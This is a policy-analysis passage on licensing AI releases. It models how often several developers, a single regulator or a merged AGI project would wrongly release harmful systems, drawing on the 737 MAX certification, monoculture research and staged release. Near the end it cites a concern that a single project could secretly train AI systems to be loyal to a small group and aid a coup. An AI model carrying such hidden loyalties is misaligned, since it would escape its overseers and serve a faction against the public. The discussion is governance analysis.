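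If the regulator is as skilled as the developers, licensing cannot do worse than five developers deciding alone, even if the developers stop screening their own systems. Licensing can do worse if the regulator is less skilled. A regulator that has a bias of 0.5 towards release and judges each application afresh lets out a system with a D of 1 in 84% of cases, compared with 58% without licensing. An unbiased regulator that also judges each application afresh, but with 1.5 times a developer's noise, lets out a system with a D of 3 in 11% of cases, about 16 times as often as the developers would without licensing.

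Application fees would do little to prevent this. Carpenter and Ting put the fee for a new drug application at $573,500 in 2004, while the FDA estimated in 1992 that a company earned an average of $10 million from one extra month on the market. A 6% chance of gaining a single month would cover the fee. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a high fee could even lead to more bad approvals, because it makes applications more credible and the regulator approves more of them. Liability after approval gives developers a more direct reason to keep checking, but Henry and Ottaviani note that drug companies are largely shielded from it unless they have misrepresented their evidence.

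Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a safety rule can lead one company to leave the work to another. A general-purpose developer brings a model to safety level β₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to β₁. They share the revenue, which in the simplest version grows with the final level of safety, and each pays for its own contribution. If the general-purpose developer gets a share δ of the revenue r, the payoffs are

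δ r β₁ − c₀ β₀² for the general-purpose developer, and

(1 − δ) r β₁ − c₁ (β₁ − β₀)² for the specialist,

where c₀ and c₁ set the costs. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either company, and it enforces this floor perfectly.

In their example, r and both costs are 1. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the general-purpose developer can cut its contribution to zero, because the specialist will still earn slightly more by doing all the work than by leaving the market. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The general-purpose developer's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's drops from 0.19 to almost zero.

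Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some floor just below the unregulated level has this effect for any split of the revenue, unless one company takes it all. Floors on both companies can avoid the effect. If the general-purpose developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and both earn more than without regulation, because neither has to worry that the other will leave the work to it.

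The result carries over to licensing only in part. Everyone in the model knows exactly how safe the product is, so nobody releases a system by mistake. The specialist in the model also has to make up any shortfall in safety, while a regulator can only refuse a license. A developer that submits an unsafe system therefore risks losing the sale, which gives it a reason to keep improving the system even if it checks less carefully. The result applies most directly to a law that licenses only the companies building products on top of a general AI model. The original developer could then do less safety work and leave those companies to satisfy the regulator.

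### Two checks with the same error

Even a diligent regulator adds nothing if it always makes the same error as the applicant, because it will approve any system that the developer overrates enough to submit. The table shows results between this extreme and full independence, for five self-screening developers and fresh rulings. Errors in different applications remain independent of one another.

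| Correlation between the applicant's error and the regulator's | D = 1 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.0009% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.04% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 58% | 0.67% |

At a D of 3, a correlation of 0.5 makes wrong releases about 45 times as common as independent errors would. The regulator still stops 94% of the harmful systems that developers submit, so a partly independent check is well worth having, though it is much weaker than you would expect from multiplying the two error rates.

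A regulator that relies on the applicant's own tests will tend towards the bottom of the table. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example, though other things also went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new aircraft designs in the United States, certified the first 737 MAX model on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Crashes of 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

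Investigators found that the aircraft's flight control software, MCAS, contributed to both accidents. The final report released by the committee's Democratic majority found that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, according to BJTonline. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The agency's approval therefore gave passengers little protection against Boeing's mistake.

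The aircraft was also the twelfth derivative of the 737, and the FAA approved it by amending an existing certificate. The FAA therefore needed to know what had changed since the earlier models, and Boeing was in the best position to know. AI developers also release new models as versions of old ones. A licence that covered updates automatically would make the regulator depend on the developer's account of what was new.

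More independent evidence would not have been enough. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported that the committee found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In those cases the agency had a separate judgment and abandoned it. In the model's terms, the regulator copied some of the applicant's errors and was also biased towards approval. An AI regulator with its own laboratory could fail in the same way if its managers could set the results aside.

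### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

A licence cannot stop a developer that the regulator has no power over. Suppose the regulator covers five developers, but two others can release the same kind of system. Those two may work abroad or publish their models' weights. Licensing replaces the five developers' judgments with the regulator's, so the number of judgments falls from seven to three.

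| Depth of harm | 7 developers | Regulator and 2 outsiders | Regulator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 70% | 40% | 16% |
| D = 2 | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| D = 3 | 0.94% | 0.40% | 0.13% |

At a D of 1, licensing lowers the chance of a wrong release from 0.70 to 0.40, not to 0.16. Even a perfect regulator would leave it at 0.29, because the outsiders could still release the system. If errors are rare and there are M outsiders, licensing N developers divides the risk by about (N + M)/(M + 1). For five developers, the risk is divided by 5 with no outsiders, 2.3 with two and 1.4 with ten.

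Licensing may also create outsiders by driving developers abroad. If two of five licensed developers moved and there were no other outsiders, the chance of a wrong release would be 40%. If four moved, it would be 58%, the same as without licensing. It would also be 58% if developers left only after a refusal, since everyone who wanted to release the system would still do so.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that licensing is unworkable because malicious developers can ignore the rule and the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. The cost of training an image recognition system to the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most before too many people could afford to train such models.

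How much time licensing would gain depends on how fast training costs fall. At the rate they have fallen for image recognition, a training run that costs 100 million dollars would cost one million after about eight and a half years. Costs for language models may fall faster. A delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare defences, but in the model it means that the number of outsiders starts low and grows.

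In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that a licence could not contain even the models it covered, because people can steal weights and copy them at no cost. He added that volunteers could train models together on ordinary gaming computers, though he admitted this would be hard to organise on a large scale. He also feared that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and the board that licensed them, and preferred to regulate risky uses.

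Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, raises a similar objection to a recent proposal to supervise AI laboratories as governments supervise banks. Banks cannot easily escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". A domestic supervisor would also have no power over developers in other countries. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather from the outside. Koonin would require transparency from domestic laboratories instead of approval before release, and spend more on defences.

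The advocates' answer is to control the computing power as well as the developers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns for binding rules, would require three licences:

- a training licence for models that take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train
- a compute licence for data centres that can carry out more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are
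- an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not make it significantly more capable

The thresholds fit together fairly well. A data centre just below the limit for a compute licence would need more than three years at full capacity to carry out 10²⁵ operations. To finish in 100 days, a developer would have to combine about a dozen such centres. That would be hard to do unnoticed with ordinary commercial data centres, though it is the kind of evasion Howard had in mind. The training threshold is weaker because, as methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit and license more and more developers.

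This reply is strongest for the first release of a new capability, when only a few companies can afford the training. Koonin also describes frontier development as concentrated in a small number of private companies. If the regulator can reach all of them, licensing can remove most of the curse at that stage. The critics have the better case later, when the same capability has become cheap or someone has published the weights.

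To deal with developers abroad, ControlAI would have many countries set up their own regulators. That helps only if the regulators respect one another's refusals. Suppose three regulators judge the same system independently, each with judgment as noisy as one developer's, and a developer needs only one approval to release it worldwide. If developers submit every system, the chance of a wrong release at a D of 1 is 40%, no better than with one regulator and two outsiders. If all three regulators have to approve, that chance falls to 0.4%, but they would block 40% of systems worth +1.

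## What is lost when many judgments are replaced by one?

A single regulator that misjudges one dangerous system may misjudge the next nine for the same reason, whereas ten separate judges would hardly ever all be wrong. And because nobody else is allowed to decide differently, nobody learns what would have happened under the opposite decision. Both losses are serious if society can recover from a wrong release and learn from it, but they matter much less if society might not recover from the first one.

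### One error in ten rulings

Suppose ten harmful systems come up for release over several years. Each has a D of about 1.64, which gives a typical decider a 5% chance of wrongly releasing it. In one arrangement, each system goes to a different decider, and their errors are independent. In the other, one regulator rules on all ten and carries the same error into every ruling.

The expected number of wrong releases is the same in both, 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. But the ten judges make at least one wrong release with probability

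1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40,

while the regulator does so only 5% of the time. When it does, all ten systems get out.

Real regulators fall between these extremes. Part of a regulator's error, such as a bias it doesn't know about, lasts from one ruling to the next, and the rest is random noise that differs with each ruling. In the middle column of the table, each part accounts for half of the variance.

| Wrong releases among ten harmful systems | Ten independent judges | One regulator, half of its error lasting | One regulator, same error every time |
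|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| At least 2 | 8.6% | 11% | 5% |
| At least 3 | 1.2% | 6.2% | 5% |
| At least 5 | 0.006% | 2.0% | 5% |
| All 10 | almost none | 0.03% | 5% |

The safest arrangement depends on how many wrong releases it takes to cause a disaster. If one is enough, the ten judges get through the series safely 60% of the time, and the regulator with a constant error does so 95% of the time. If society can cope with two wrong releases but not three, the ten judges are safest. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of wrong releases, because each one makes the others harder to deal with, the average harm is 0.7 units with ten judges, 1.6 with the half-lasting error and 5 with the constant one.

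A lasting error is at least easier to discover. In the middle case, one wrong release raises the chance of wrongly releasing the next harmful system from 5% to 24%, which is a strong reason to review the rule. Independent judges have no common mistake to correct, but if a regulator with a constant error noticed its first wrong release in time and corrected the error, the expected number of wrong releases would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. All ten failures would therefore occur mainly when the harm takes so long to appear that the regulator has already approved the other nine systems.

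The ten judges also differ from the AI market because each system goes to only one of them. If any of five developers could release each system, the curse would apply to all ten systems. At a D of 2, the developers would make at least one wrong release in the series 68% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a regulator with a constant error. They would do better than the regulator only if a disaster required four or more wrong releases (1.7% against 2.3%). A government that wanted independent judgments without the curse could set up several panels and send each system to one of them at random.

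### Does the harm stay where the decision was made?

Economists have often argued that a government that doesn't know which policy is best should try more than one. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagined a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills anyone left untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everybody the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies, whereas if it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive.

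Spreading the decision leaves the expected number of survivors the same, as in the ten rulings, but here it also rules out the worst outcome, because everybody dies only if the agency gets every patient's treatment wrong. An irreversible AI catastrophe is different, because one bad choice is enough to cause it.

Manski's general rule limits regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one. Suppose the existing policy has a known value W, and a new one could be worth anything from L to U. If a fraction z of the population gets the new policy, the largest possible regret is (1 − z)(U − W) if the new policy is better and z(W − L) if it is worse. The two are equal, and the larger of them is as small as possible, when

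z = (U − W)/(U − L).

If a release could do one unit of good or one unit of harm, and blocking it is worth zero, half the population should get it. This limits the largest possible regret to 0.5, compared with 1 for releasing it to everyone or to no one. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the general result. Suppose U and L are the release's best and worst possible values, scaled so that U − L = 1, and z is the share of the population that should get it to minimize the maximum regret. That split has a maximum regret of z(1 − z), while the better all-or-nothing choice has a maximum regret equal to the smaller of z and 1 − z.

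The benefit of splitting almost disappears when the possible harm is much larger than the possible good. If the worst case is 999 times as large as the best one, minimax regret gives the system to one person in a thousand, and the maximum regret is 0.999, against 1 for a complete block. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) contrasts minimax regret with maximin, which ranks policies only by their worst outcomes. Maximin would not split at all, and would block any release whose worst case is worse than that of the status quo.

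The rule also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of people who get the new policy. Manski recognised this limit and gave the example of carbon emissions. A government can set different emission rules for different companies, but it can't confine the effects to those companies, because "we inhabit one Earth". If releasing an AI system to one person in a thousand could cause the whole catastrophe, a partial release would carry all of the danger and a thousandth of the benefit. It would then be worse than a full release, and the only sensible options would be to release the system to everyone or to no one. Publishing a model's weights is roughly such a case. For ordinary misuse of a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, harm grows with the number of users, and Manski's argument works well.

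The American version of the argument treats states as laboratories. In 1932 Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis praised the federal system because one state could try an experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Callander and Harstad (2015) modelled such experiments in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*. In their model, each of two districts can try a policy at a cost of k. If the trial succeeds, which happens with probability p, the policy is worth 1 to any district that adopts it. A district whose own trial fails can copy its neighbour's success.

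If the districts want the same things, the second trial is useful only when it succeeds and the first fails. That happens with probability p(1 − p), and both districts then gain, so the second trial is worth running if

2p(1 − p) > k.

The model assumes that a failed trial costs only k and hurts nobody else. Suppose instead that each failure also does harm H to the country as a whole. The condition becomes

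2p(1 − p) > k + (1 − p)H,

which requires H to be less than 2p − k/(1 − p). The second trial is therefore never worth running if a failure would do more harm than a success would do good in both districts together, however likely it is to succeed. Irreversible AI releases are well beyond that limit.

Callander and Harstad found that independent districts experiment badly even where failures are harmless. Each district wants its neighbour to run trials instead of waiting to copy, so it may choose a policy that suits the neighbour less, and sometimes one that suits itself less too. A central government can improve matters by letting both districts experiment first and then imposing one policy on them, since each then competes to have its own policy chosen. In American health reform, for example, the federal government eventually adopted elements of the Massachusetts scheme (Stanford GSB, 2015).

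Trying different approaches and then copying what works suits AI licensing rules better than AI releases. Countries could vary their test methods, deadlines and standards of proof. A bad licensing procedure is easy to replace, although a system it approved may not be easy to recall.

### When many fail together

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies the same tension in banking. A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of assets is less likely to fail. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same assets, and one bad year can make them all fail together. A regulator that looks only at each bank's own risk will approve of this, while one that cares most about avoiding several failures at once would prefer the banks to differ.

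The argument depends on failures doing more harm together than they would separately. A banking system can absorb one bank's failure, but twenty failures cause a crisis. Many AI harms could work like this. A country's security teams might handle one newly released hacking tool but not ten, especially if all ten exploited the same weakness. For such harms, a regulator that makes the same error every time is dangerous even if each of its rulings is as good as anyone else's. The argument fails for a release that would be catastrophic by itself, because further failures would add little to the damage.

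Spreading risk can also do harm in finance. *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez, 2013) modelled how shocks travel through networks of institutions and found that diversification became harmful once about 2% of shocks came from a fat-tailed distribution. Links between institutions let them share small losses, but also carry very large losses to institutions that would otherwise have escaped them. The 2% figure is specific to the model and doesn't give a precise threshold for AI, but the general result is relevant because what protects against frequent small harms can increase the risk from rare, extreme ones.

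### Many institutions, one algorithm

Computer scientists call it a "monoculture" when many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm. If the algorithm underrates someone, all of them may refuse that person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person.

What is lost depends on where the errors come from. Some come from random choices that the algorithm makes during training, and rerunning it with new ones can correct them. Others come from the data. If a rare group makes up a share p of the population, a sample of n people contains nobody from that group with probability (1 − p)^n, and every model trained on the sample may then fail on the group. For a group of one in a thousand and a sample of a thousand people, that probability is 37%. Tripling the sample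 lowers it to 5%, but training more models on the old sample doesn't change it. In the same way, ten reviewers who rely on the same incident records will all miss a danger the records leave out.

This research counts a failure when every model rejects the same person, since a loan applicant needs only one bank to say yes. The equivalent error in AI releases is blocking a system that should have been released. But a dangerous system is released if even one judge mistakenly approves it, so the independence between judges that protects a good applicant also lets more dangerous systems through.

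Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the problem with relying on one algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out whether employers use one algorithm or many. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out under both systems. They add that the result changes if employers hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because more algorithms then mean more people hired. AI releases follow the threshold rule because the market has no fixed number of places, so more independent judges mean more releases, both good and bad.

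Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm uses less information than a varied set of equally good ones. It also tends to favour familiar job candidates over unfamiliar ones about whom employers could learn something. A single algorithm that combined all the varied ones could do at least as well as they do separately, though it is unclear whether anyone could build it. A regulator can combine judgments more simply by following the majority of several independent assessors.

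### Nobody sees the opposite ruling

When two authorities rule differently on similar systems, people can compare the results. Under a single authority, they see only what followed from its ruling and have to guess what a different ruling would have led to.

The missing information is mostly about good systems that the regulator blocked. A wrong release may cause visible harm, after which the regulator can tighten its rule. But nobody can observe the benefits a blocked system would have produced, so the regulator has no similar prompt to relax the rule. If it corrected only the mistakes it could see, it would become stricter over time and stay that way. In practice, complaints from companies and customers push the regulator to relax its rule, but they are poor evidence because companies also complain about justified refusals. Manski argues more generally in *Status Quo Deference and Policy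 Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions which favour the status quo can keep a society from learning the merits of innovations.

Rules can also shape what people invent. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, warned that when AI researchers converge on one method, early choices constrain later ones and fewer people explore alternatives. A regulator whose tests fit only today's designs could have the same effect, because a developer with a safer but unfamiliar design would have no accepted way to show that it is safer.

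Separate authorities provide comparisons only when they disagree. Two independent authorities, each as noisy as one developer, disagree about 27% of the time on a system worth +1 or −1, or 19% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. When they disagree over a good system, people see what they would otherwise have missed. But when they disagree over a harmful one, one authority has released it, so people suffer the harm as they learn from the comparison. What they learn is worth the harm from a flawed chatbot but clearly not worth an irreversible catastrophe.

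One such comparison was possible in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic kept a model of similar hacking ability from general release. A single regulator would have made one decision for both. The comparison lasted only a few weeks, which was too short to reveal slow harms. But a single regulator's errors could be easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all the outcomes come from one algorithm.

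#### Staged release

A single regulator can create comparisons of its own by approving a system for some users before others. In an example from Manski, students in a school district complete 2.7 of the four high-school grades on average, and nobody knows how a new preparatory programme would change that. Under his rule, 32.5% of students get the programme at first. As results arrive and narrow the range of possible effects, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. If the results had been bad, the share would have fallen.

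An AI regulator could likewise license a system for a limited group, compare people who have access with people who don't, and then widen or withdraw the licence. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses and is easy to recognise, 30,000 uses have a 95% chance of revealing it. The regulator could also choose a few borderline systems by lot for small trials, to learn about the kinds it usually refuses. Experiments run by a central body are not unusual. Wiseman and Owen describe rigorous ones that American federal agencies designed and largely ran themselves, and they think people overrate the states as laboratories.

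A staged release works only while the regulator can still stop it. The system has to stay on servers that the company controls, and the first group of users must be unable to cause a catastrophe. A small trial will also miss harms that appear after years or only once millions of people use the system. Drug regulators face a similar problem. Manski explains in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* that short trials judge a new treatment by early substitutes for the outcomes that matter. The equivalent for AI would be using the number of requests blocked in the first month to predict the damage over ten years.

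#### Outside review

Where even a small trial is too dangerous, independent reviewers could examine the regulator's evidence on every system, blocked or approved, and record how they would have ruled. If the regulator had a bias of 0.5 that a reviewer did not share, the average difference between their estimates would be two standard errors from zero after 32 systems. Comparing the regulator with the average of five reviewers would reduce that to about 20 systems. This method is slow, but it doesn't require anyone to know the systems' true values.

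Reviewers can show that the regulator disagrees with other experts, but they can't show who is right or detect an error that everyone shares. Giving reviewers the power to overturn refusals but not approvals would give every harmful system a second chance at release, just as when two developers can each release alone. A reviewer who can only publish a dissent, or ask the regulator to reconsider in light of new evidence, adds information without adding another way for a dangerous system to be released.

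### Has acting alone mostly been good?

Much progress began with people who ignored the majority. In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein argues that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms in most areas. The examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted hand-washing before other doctors accepted it; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack in 1983. People who act alone already face punishment, loss of funding and pressure to conform, so Hornbein sees a general rule of deference as one more obstacle to progress.

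Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is not at all clear that the world would be better off if everyone in the past had deferred to the group. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among the people with access to the papers, he would probably have concluded that he should keep them secret.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several replies to the objection that some people who acted alone, such as Daniel Ellsberg, did good. People may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. A vote on Ellsberg's leak could have included people outside the government, many of whom might have favoured it. And past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse, by increasing it, brought them closer to the right amount.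 This last reply gives little support to AI companies acting alone today, because Ellsberg risked prison, whereas a company that releases a powerful model can expect customers and investment.

Hornbein's examples also differ from a dangerous release. Petrov's decision helped to prevent an irreversible act, so it resembles a refusal more than a release. Hand-washing was reversible, since other doctors could try it in one ward and stop if it failed. Schindler and Tubman opposed people who did not share their aims. The unilateralist's curse concerns people who want the same thing but disagree about the facts, so it never implied that anyone should defer to slaveholders. A commenter on Hornbein's essay made the same good objection about shared aims in the cases of Ellsberg and Galileo.

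A closer parallel is the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, which the 2016 paper discusses. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but by then he could no longer undo what he had started. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether he was wrong to speak.

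Another commenter suggested that acting alone may suddenly stop being good, because new technologies can have global and irreversible effects. Someone replied that people in every age could have said the same. The reply has some force, but the historical record can't settle the question, since a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. If each of 100 bold acts carried an independent 1% chance of such a disaster, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them all, and the survivors would find no such disaster in their history.

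Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says that the dangers there are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. That is doubtful for AI, because developers may not know what a new system can do until they have tested it, and sometimes not even then. Hornbein's demand for arguments about specific harms is still sound for a licensing law. It supports licensing the few kinds of system that could do irreversible damage and leaving people free to act alone on the rest.

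A third commenter proposed that people form their own views and argue for them, but take the views of others into account before any important step. Licensing is compatible with this as long as the regulator controls releases and not opinions.

### One project or several developers?

Some proposals go further than a single regulator and would merge the leading Western developers into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good, but they were very uncertain and advised others not to be confident that it would help.

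Merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce the racing that gives each company a reason to neglect safety. But China might respond by speeding up its own work, and governments could restrain the Western race through regulation instead. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine one another's systems or try to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect of a merger on security is unclear too. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target for thieves.

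Hadshar and Davidson worried most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its wrongdoing, and it would work closely with the US government. It could keep its best systems for itself, and a small group might secretly train them to be loyal to that group. In the worst case, this could help someone carry out a coup.

These objections apply much less to a licensing authority, which could rule on every release while several companies continued to build systems, criticise one another and sell to the public. The table compares the arrangements only on release errors, assuming equal skill, independent errors and one application each. Licensed developers screen their own systems first, and the regulator gives all of them the same ruling.

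| Who builds and who decides | Wrong release, D = 1 | Wrong release, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, each deciding for itself | 58% | 11% |
| One project, deciding for itself | 16% | 2.3% |
| Five developers, one licensing authority | 9.2% | 0.25% |
| One project, one licensing authority | 2.5% | 0.05% |

A single project that decides for itself removes the curse, but it makes more wrong releases than five licensed developers because nobody checks its judgment. A licensed single project does best in the table, but its advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because a regulator with only one developer to learn from would tend to share that developer's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, its figure rises from 2.5% to about 6%.

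The case against a single licensed project therefore rests mainly on concentrated power, which is a danger even if the project never releases anything. A licensing authority could create that danger by refusing every developer but one, so its decisions about who may compete need as much outside scrutiny as its decisions about safety.
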